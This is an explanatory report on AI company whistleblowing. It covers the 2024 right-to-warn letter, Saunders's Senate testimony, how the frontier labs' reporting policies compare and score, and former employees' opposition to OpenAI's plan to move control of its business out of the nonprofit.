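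An employee can also be wrong. The engineer might not know that another team had run the weapons test and filed the results elsewhere. A mistaken report to the board would waste a few hours, but a mistaken newspaper story could do serious damage, and the company might have to reveal more secrets to rebut it. Requiring employees to report internally first should catch many such errors. But the signatories did not require an employee to have reasonable grounds, or the danger to be serious. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, and people could make that argument about almost any product.

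Partly for these reasons, Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but thinks companies would do more harm than good by fully adopting the fourth. He doubts that any promise not to retaliate would be credible. If the danger is great enough, he thinks employees should break the rules and accept the consequences, though he considers it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. Some brave people will do this whatever the rules are. But it is an unreliable way to inform the public, because the public may not hear about the skipped test if the engineer can't afford to lose her job.

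Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, complained that the signatories had revealed too little. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton also found surprisingly little in the letter about what safe development would look like. He allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The signatories might also have had little to report. Readers cannot tell which explanation is true, though someone able to examine the evidence in confidence could.

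### Who would receive the reports?

In 2024 the United States had no regulator for frontier AI, so even a company willing to set up a hotline would have had difficulty meeting the second principle. If an adequate process has to include a competent regulator, the company's employees might keep their freedom to go public indefinitely, whatever the company did.

Saunders suggests that where no regulator has the expertise, an independent organisation should take its place. It would have to protect the secrets it received, and the company must not give it any incentive to keep problems quiet. He does not explain who would pay for it. One candidate at the time was the AI Safety Institute, a part of the US Commerce Department with technical staff. It had just agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, but an agreement to test models does not give employees a way to report their employer.

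OpenAI's public reply did not address the four principles. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and the company's own safety leaders. According to AIWI, the hotline dated from April and the committee from late May. Both might help an employee whose manager was the problem, but neither would take a concern outside the company, which was what the signatories most wanted from a reporting process. Ziegler replied that it was hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly. Google declined to comment.

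### Saunders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Saunders took the demands to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, where he testified with Toner, Mitchell and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders was the only one of the four who had signed the letter, and *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) includes its full text as an appendix.

He was more specific than the letter. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". For long periods during his three years there, he said, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. His own team had been responsible for finding ways to control systems more capable than their supervisors. It had to work out its methods as it went along, and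 it no longer existed by the time of the hearing.

The security flaw is a good test of the four principles. Outsiders could not see it, and an employee might have struggled to name a law it broke. But announcing it before it was fixed would have helped thieves find it. An employee who found it would have needed the confidential channel in the second principle, and should have hesitated a long time before going public under the fourth.

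Saunders told the senators that nobody yet knew how to ensure that AI able to do most human jobs would be safe and controlled. He put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more. But he also said he believed people could work out how to make the technology safe. He wanted the law to require outside testing before and after a model's release. He also wanted employees to have a clear point of contact in government and legal protection for reporting suspected harms or risks to society, as well as suspected crimes.

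The other witnesses explained why an employee would need both. Mitchell had to teach herself when a report would count as whistleblowing and when it would only break her non-disclosure agreement. She wished employees could call an agency and ask about a hypothetical case. According to Hendrix, Toner added that a worried employee should not have to guess whether a problem with an AI model was financial enough for the SEC to protect whoever reported it.

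## Which of the letter's principles have AI companies adopted?

By mid-2026, most frontier AI companies let staff report dangers anonymously within the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped most of their bans on criticism. No company had published a general promise that employees could share confidential evidence of a risk with the public, which was the letter's fourth principle.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic's covers just part of the subject. Outsiders know about the other companies' policies mainly from the companies' answers to 16 survey questions, and they cannot check answers about policies that a company keeps private. The answers appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and, with updates, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

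### Bans on criticism

AI companies have made the most progress on the first principle, which would end bans on criticising a company over risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its only remaining non-disparagement clauses were mutual. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. In 2025 it also said that none of its agreements contained terms that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. That is hard to take literally, since a company with valuable trade secrets presumably has confidentiality agreements. Google DeepMind said its clauses limited public disclosure but left staff free to report inside the company or to regulators.

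Meta still enforces a ban on disparagement. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops her from promoting it or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The first principle might not have helped her, because it concerns criticism over AI risk. But a safety researcher at Meta could reasonably conclude from her case that the company is willing to enforce its contracts.

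### OpenAI's reporting policy

In October 2024, six months after it opened its Integrity Line, OpenAI (2024) became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy, a three-page document. Staff and contractors could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which took anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI forbade its staff to try to identify anyone who used the line anonymously.

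The policy was weaker on what people could report. Its safety category covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies. OpenAI sent complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. An engineer could report as a policy violation that nobody had run a promised weapons test, but if she thought the test was too weak, her complaint would probably go to the people who had chosen it.

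On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy. Anyone working for the company may now report a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no rule forbids it. Examples include failures to follow the Preparedness Framework and weak safeguards against known misuse. The letter's principles also covered former employees, but the policy covers them only in the European Union.

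OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns with relevant experts. It may send a concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already handling it. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It does investigate reports of misconduct, which it aims to acknowledge within two business days and update the employee on within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. The engineer might therefore do better to report the missing test as misconduct, but she would need reason to believe that someone had deliberately broken a safety policy.

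OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line, and it can send that person questions through the line. This falls short of the verifiable anonymity in the letter, because staff still have to trust the company's claim. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that any company had an outside body certify its reporting system.

### Anthropic's partial policy

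Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing the dangers of increasingly capable models. A separate, unpublished policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct.

Anthropic's employees and board members can report anonymously through a system from NAVEX, an outside supplier. AIWI thought that research partners, including organisations that test Anthropic's models, could probably use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they are about that officer. Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

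Anthropic can change what counts as a breach by rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic ought to pause may now have no breach to report under the published policy. Anthropic's survey answers suggest it also accepts reports of other credible safety concerns, presumably under the private policy.

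### What the companies say about their channels

Google publishes a code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but not its full whistleblowing policies. Meta has a similar public code and a private whistleblower policy. In 2026 it was drafting rules for reports about AI, covering breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, has published no whistleblowing policy. The entries below for Google DeepMind and xAI are based on their 2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not return the 2026 survey.

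| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Anyone working for OpenAI; also former employees in the EU | Employees, board members and probably research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | No answer |
| **On what** | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework and other credible safety concerns | Lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework and other credible safety concerns | Lawbreaking |
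| **Who handles reports** | Compliance, with relevant experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal staff, and human resources | Under the draft AI rules: governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Compliance or legal staff |
| **Anonymity** | Yes; OpenAI says it cannot see identifying metadata | Yes, through NAVEX | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes under the draft AI rules; safeguards unknown | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
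| **Protection for going public** | Only where EU law gives it | Claimed in 2025; no credit for it in the 2026 index | Claimed, but the policy is private | No evidence of any | No, regulators only |

Neither published policy describes the process in the second principle, which would reach the board, regulators and independent experts. At OpenAI the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee. Google DeepMind's written policy comes closest, because it lists board members, public authorities and an independent third party among the possible recipients. But that third party could be a hotline contractor with no expertise in AI.

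### Why company lawyers should not run the channel

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, employees could take concerns directly to the legal team, which had a central part in handling them. A company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. If the engineer reports a missing test to them and later sues over her dismissal, they or their colleagues will defend the case already knowing what evidence she has. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, that company lawyers need not pass a whistleblower's complaint to the government.

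The lawyers' involvement could also keep evidence out of court. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice, and OpenAI has not ruled out claiming it over discussions of a report. An employee who sued might therefore never see the records showing why the company fired her.

Moving safety concerns to Compliance in 2026 reduced this problem, though AIWI could not tell whether that team was very independent of the lawyers and executives. An employee who disagrees with Compliance's decision has no stated right of appeal.

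Some whistleblower lawyers advise people to avoid internal channels altogether. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. That number is less alarming than it looks, because about three-quarters of the successful whistleblowers in the SEC's 2021 report had also started internally, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, an internal report can expose an employee to retaliation, so AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer first.

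### Open criticism and going public

The third principle, a culture of open criticism, is hard to judge from documents. OpenAI's policy says that the company values and protects good-faith internal disagreement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had once been able to disagree openly and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They said their dismissals had left colleagues unsure what was allowed. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, KJZZ reported.

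OpenAI's policy comes close to reversing the fourth principle by listing "media leaks" among the misconduct that staff should report. The exception is in an appendix for the EU, which says the law may protect someone who goes public after other channels have failed, because the danger is imminent, or because they reasonably fear that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions resemble what the thirteen insiders requested. An OpenAI engineer in Ireland might therefore be able to tell a newspaper about the missing test, but the policy gives a colleague in San Francisco no such assurance.

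Even so, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy fully protected people who report outside the company. The institute had asked about journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but OpenAI's explanatory note referred only to government agencies. Google DeepMind chose the same answer, but its policy is private, so outsiders can't check the answer against it. Anthropic also chose that answer in 2025, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure. The institute lowered that score to 0 in 2026, when it could read Anthropic's published policy.

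Companies defend these limits mainly as protecting trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) says its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology has implications for US national security. Transformer describes a broader fear among executives that companies would become unmanageable if staff could release secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

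OpenAI's policy does not adopt Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other private information. It treats any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct.

### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, and more than 35 signatories joined it, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* says a company should first publish its whole whistleblowing policy and then publish evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI argues that this would do a company little harm because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

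One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Four of the six companies in the campaign (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral) had still not published a full policy by December 2025. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the same four still had not published one.

AIWI can claim some influence on OpenAI. It had specialists assess the 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. By AIWI's count, the 2026 version wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. But OpenAI said it had already begun the revision, and California's SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal channel, had come into force eleven days before the new policy appeared.

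SB 53 also makes it hard to tell why Anthropic published its policy. AIWI praised the company for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but it did so two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic still deserves some credit, because the law did not require it to publish this policy. The company also promised to monitor whether the policy was working, though it did not commit to publishing figures regularly.

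### What staff think, and how the policies score

AIWI's earlier interviews with current and former lab workers suggested that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI quotes both respondents but does not say how many others shared their views. Workers with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

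A larger survey with Coventry University in 2026 could give better evidence. AIWI invited staff at six companies to say what stops them from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The survey includes trivia questions that only a lab employee is likely to be able to answer, which helps detect impostors without identifying anyone. AIWI has promised a report but does not plan to rank the companies.

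The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and gives 0 where it has no information. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave the first scores in July 2025. The institute published new scores under the same title that November, and a third set followed in the 2026 index.

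| | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The institute gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 in the first round. The gap between that score and the best company's is informative, but the scores don't reliably rank the top three. In 2026 OpenAI's mark for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0, although its new policy describes such a channel. Google DeepMind got 0 for acknowledging reports within a week, even though it had told the institute that it did so. The steep rise in its score during 2025 may also reflect fuller survey answers rather than better protection.

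The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that any company checked for retaliation against whistleblowers for a full year after an investigation, or tracked how well its reporting system worked.

### When a company has to keep its promise

An employee can't necessarily sue a company for breaking its own whistleblowing policy. Contracts at American technology companies typically let the employer dismiss staff at will. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company says so explicitly and does not disclaim those rights in the employment contract. AIWI therefore wants every policy to specify who can enforce it. OpenAI's policy does not, and the company can revise it at any time.

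OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers isolating a person or reducing their responsibilities, the subtle punishments that AIWI's respondent feared. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If the engineer got a bad review a month after her report, OpenAI would judge her complaint, and she would have to persuade it that the review was dishonest.

Statutes make some of these promises legal duties. SB 53 requires the anonymous channel, and EU law protects some disclosures to the press. Where no statute applies, employees are mostly relying on the company's concern for its reputation to make it follow its policy.

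## Why did former employees oppose OpenAI's restructuring?

Former employees opposed the restructuring because they feared that the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would in future answer mainly to shareholders. OpenAI began as a charity, so it had a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and state officials could take it to court if it did not. That duty was much harder to drop than a whistleblowing policy, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to move control of its business out of the charity. The following April, 17 former employees signed an open letter or a court brief against the plan, and five of them signed both.

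### A charity in control of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit may earn money and pay salaries, but it has no shareholders, and its directors must serve the purpose written in its founding documents. OpenAI's articles of incorporation rule out "the private gain of any person".

According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised about $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019 its leaders thought building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and offer equity to staff.

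OpenAI (2019) explained that the nonprofit would stay in charge through its board, which controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The Charter sets out the principles OpenAI follows in pursuing its mission, including a promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

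### How the profit cap worked

The subsidiary also capped each investor's return at a multiple of the money they had put in. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

Suppose this stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the stake earned only $400 million, the cap would not apply and the nonprofit would get nothing from it. The cap mattered only if OpenAI made enormous profits, but its founders thought it might if it built AGI.

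Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in single digits. At a multiple of five, an investor with the same $10 million stake would receive at most $50 million, leaving $2.95 billion for the nonprofit. The same post cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase compounded, the first investor's limit would pass $2 billion within four years, and the nonprofit's part of the $3 billion would fall to about $930 million. This would weaken the cap, but with ordinary shares the investor would keep the whole $3 billion.

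### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's plan, published on 27 December 2024, would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The corporation would have ordinary shares, adopt OpenAI's mission as its public purpose, and "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares, hire its own staff, and support charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

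OpenAI wanted the change partly because, it wrote, the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" under the existing structure. Its critics thought this restriction was the structure's best feature.

Two former OpenAI leaders objected to the restructuring almost at once. Miles Brundage, who had led its work on AI policy, worried that a separate, well-funded nonprofit would leave the new corporation free to become a "normal company", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports. Jan Leike, who had resigned that May, wrote that this was not what he had signed up for.

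### The argument of "Not For Private Gain"

The fullest case against the plan was an open letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former employees, nonprofit groups and academics. The signatories included three Nobel laureates: the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter was dated 17 April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025), and became public six days later.

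Reports differ on how many former OpenAI employees signed the letter. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine. Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* counted Page Hedley "and nine other" former workers, and the published list supports that total of ten. Goldman's list omits Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018 and is the first signatory on the letter.

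The signatories' argument starts from the charity's purpose. They pointed out that OpenAI's mission had never been to build AGI, even though the company was trying to do so. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in 2019 that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, whoever built it. The Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve that goal. If the signatories are right about the mission, OpenAI could not justify a change merely by showing that it would help the company get to AGI first.

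They also argued that the purpose creates a legal duty. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1991 that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets. OpenAI's directors had to carry out that duty for the public's benefit. Altman himself had testified to the Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. The board could consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, for example to raise money for safety research, but it could not favour investors at the mission's expense.

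Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Most shareholders want higher returns, so they would seldom sue directors for favoring profit over that purpose. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a report in the newsletter Obsolete, adds that legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

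The signatories then compared six safeguards under the existing structure and the plan:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown |
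| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default |
| OpenAI promises to stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Unknown |

The evidence for some of these losses was stronger than for others. The first two followed from the legal form OpenAI had chosen. The loss of profit caps was based on press reports, and two others were listed only because OpenAI had not said what it would do. But the signatories did not need to prove that OpenAI had already decided to drop its other promises, because a company with no enforceable duty to the public can drop them later.

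The fifth safeguard could matter most if OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, gave Microsoft no right to AGI, so the nonprofit could have offered cheap access to the technology or handed control of it to a government. Under the restructuring plan, AGI would presumably belong to the new corporation and its investors.

### Why no payment could replace control

OpenAI said the nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation and become one of the best-resourced charities in history. The signatories replied that a fair price was irrelevant, because a charity formed to make AGI safe for humanity does not fulfil that purpose by paying for hospitals. They compared the nonprofit to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Selling that control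 in 1943 to fund other good causes would have defeated the charity's purpose.

Case law gave this argument some support. In a 1977 case about a hospital charity, a California court ruled that a charity cannot justify a new use of its assets by showing that the new use is desirable. In 2002, when a school's charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate company Hershey Foods, a Pennsylvania court found that even a price that included a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind judges in Delaware or California. Still, a school can at least spend the proceeds of a sale on teaching, whereas no one was offering to sell OpenAI's nonprofit comparable influence over another leading AI company.

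The signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid anything for control. It already owned a claim on the subsidiary's future profits, and OpenAI described the deal as an exchange of that claim for shares. If the claim were worth $40 billion, for example, and the nonprofit received $40 billion in shares, it would be giving up control for nothing. The real figures were not public, and OpenAI had put no separate value on control.

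### Had nonprofit control worked?

OpenAI's critics listed many failings by the company, including rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, and exit agreements that silenced departing staff. But the nonprofit had been in control the whole time, which was awkward for their case. It had also dismissed Altman in 2023 but failed to keep him out, and several of the critics had warned in the right-to-warn letter that special governance structures were not enough.

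The signatories answered in a footnote that the remedy for a broken commitment is to enforce it. That is partly reasonable, since a weak board with a legal duty to the public is easier to fix than a board without one. But the safeguard then depends on outside officials who are willing to act. The signatories seem to have recognised this, because they asked for more than a halt to the plan. They wanted most directors to have no financial interest in the business, and the board to have its own staff and budget, relevant expertise and prompt answers from management. They also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

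These demands are for a better-run OpenAI, which fits the diagnosis that the problem is competence. The signatories said explicitly that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, benefited from that commitment, and now wanted to get out of it under the same pressure the standard was meant to resist.

### Why the letter went to two attorneys general

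An ordinary company's owners can sue directors who betray them. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous or scattered to protect themselves, so American states give that task to their attorneys general. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, describes the attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there.

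California had authority because OpenAI operates and holds its charitable assets there. *Section 12598* of the California Government Code (2024) makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, protecting their assets, and making sure charities comply with their articles of incorporation. Attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could demand information from OpenAI, go to court to enforce its directors' duties, and try to block a transaction that violated the charity's purpose.

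The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already investigating. Jennings, in Delaware, began her review on 9 October 2024, after press reports of a restructuring. She disclosed it in a brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). On 6 December, Bonta's office in California asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. Johnson's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To A For-Profit Company* reports that a deputy attorney general reminded the company that those assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

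States rarely intervene in a company's basic structure, and when they do, the case usually concerns a nonprofit hospital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Delaware hired a law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help it deal with OpenAI. Bonta and Jennings were among the few officials who could have stopped the plan. The signatories warned them that they would lose much of their power over OpenAI if they let it proceed, because they supervised the charity, which would no longer run the business. The signatories also sent 13 questions for the two officials to put to OpenAI, including what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and who would have recourse if the new corporation did something clearly harmful to humanity.

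A separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups had petitioned Bonta earlier that month, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The coalition accused OpenAI of having already let charitable assets be used for private profit, and it emphasized getting the nonprofit a fair price more than the April letter did.

### What former employees said they had been told

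On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's federal lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the right-to-warn group, filed the brief. Four of the twelve had also signed the 2024 letter: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright.

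The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. They said the company had used nonprofit control to recruit them, especially those who worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some had turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they expected the nonprofit to keep development ethical. They argued that under the new structure OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a safer project, since its shareholders would want it to race ahead.

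Todor Markov accused Altman in his declaration of lying about the exit agreements. He also said that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff, and that the Charter put no real check on the company's growth. Markov had joined a competitor, but he said that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

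OpenAI's own documents support part of this account. Employees signed papers that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake, so the structure very likely played some part in recruitment. But in its 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that it might update the arrangements "as the world changes", though its commitment to the mission would remain. It had therefore not promised staff a permanent structure, and their better argument is that OpenAI could not keep its commitment to the mission once it had given up nonprofit control.

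OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that the new corporation would have the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees worked. The comparison is accurate about corporate form, but Anthropic did not start as a charity with a duty to keep control. When OpenAI made a similar remark about the open letter, the coalition pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

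Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief and did not decide whether the former employees were right. She said it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her, which concerned whether parts of Musk's case could go ahead.

### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI's main argument, set out in a court filing against Musk on 9 April (OpenAI, 2025), was that it could not pursue its mission without far more money. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier, and nearly 1.2 million times as much as GPT-1 in 2018. Google, Amazon, Meta and Musk's own xAI were spending billions on AI and competing for the same chips and researchers. All of OpenAI's significant competitors could offer conventional equity, while OpenAI offered an unfamiliar interest in capped profits.

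OpenAI said that some investors in recent funding rounds had insisted on a right to withhold money, or to get it back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. Goldman reported that OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI argued that if the restructuring failed, its mission would suffer and competitors that did not share that mission would gain.

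OpenAI also rejected the word "conversion", arguing that the nonprofit would continue to exist with the same mission, which the new corporation would also adopt. The nonprofit would no longer have its money tied up in an unusual profit interest and could do more than supervise a company. This addresses the fear that the charity would disappear, but not the April letter, whose signatories accepted that the charity would survive and objected to its losing control.

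The need for capital is the most convincing part of OpenAI's case. A nonprofit in charge of a company that has fallen far behind would have little influence over AGI. But the signatories noticed that the investors' complaints, as OpenAI had described them, were about the profit caps. Removing the caps would not require ending the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI had not explained why it needed to do both.

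OpenAI sent Bonta a 13-page letter on 15 May, mainly to answer the California coalition. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance structure, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. According to the newsletter, this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round than was on offer. Both could be true, since some investors may turn down a round that is popular with others. OpenAI's argument is weakened more by its own decision, made ten days before the letter and confirmed in it, to keep the nonprofit in control (OpenAI, 2025), though critics soon disputed how much control the nonprofit would really have. If OpenAI could still raise the money it needed under that arrangement, the original plan would have given up more of the nonprofit's power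 than necessary.

The lawyers also defended the staff who had demanded Altman's return in 2023, calling it outrageous that the coalition had linked their support for him to their financial stakes. A former employee who signed the staff letter told Obsolete that a sale of employee shares was under way at the time and that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The share sale makes the coalition's suspicion more plausible, though one anonymous account cannot establish why hundreds of people signed.

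### Were the critics helping Musk?

OpenAI had good reason to distrust Musk, who stood to gain if the restructuring failed. OpenAI says he agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company, then demanded to be that company's chief executive, with a majority of the equity and control of the board. The other founders refused. He later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, left in 2018, and founded xAI in 2023. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI's board unanimously rejected as a sham. These are OpenAI's claims in a lawsuit, though it quoted Musk's own emails to support several of them.

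In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers extended this suspicion to other critics. They wrote that the company's most powerful detractors had sponsored a false account of it for commercial reasons, and that arguments against the restructuring echoed those of its competitors. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, complained that OpenAI was now implying that the coalition's members worked with Musk. Not For Private Gain replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors or Musk.

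Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy, filed a brief in Musk's case in December 2024. Its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring, but not his request that the court halt much of OpenAI's other business. Markov said that his own intervention had nothing to do with Musk. The legal question of whether a charity may give up control of its business would be the same even if Musk had paid for every one of these letters.

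### The demands for critics' records

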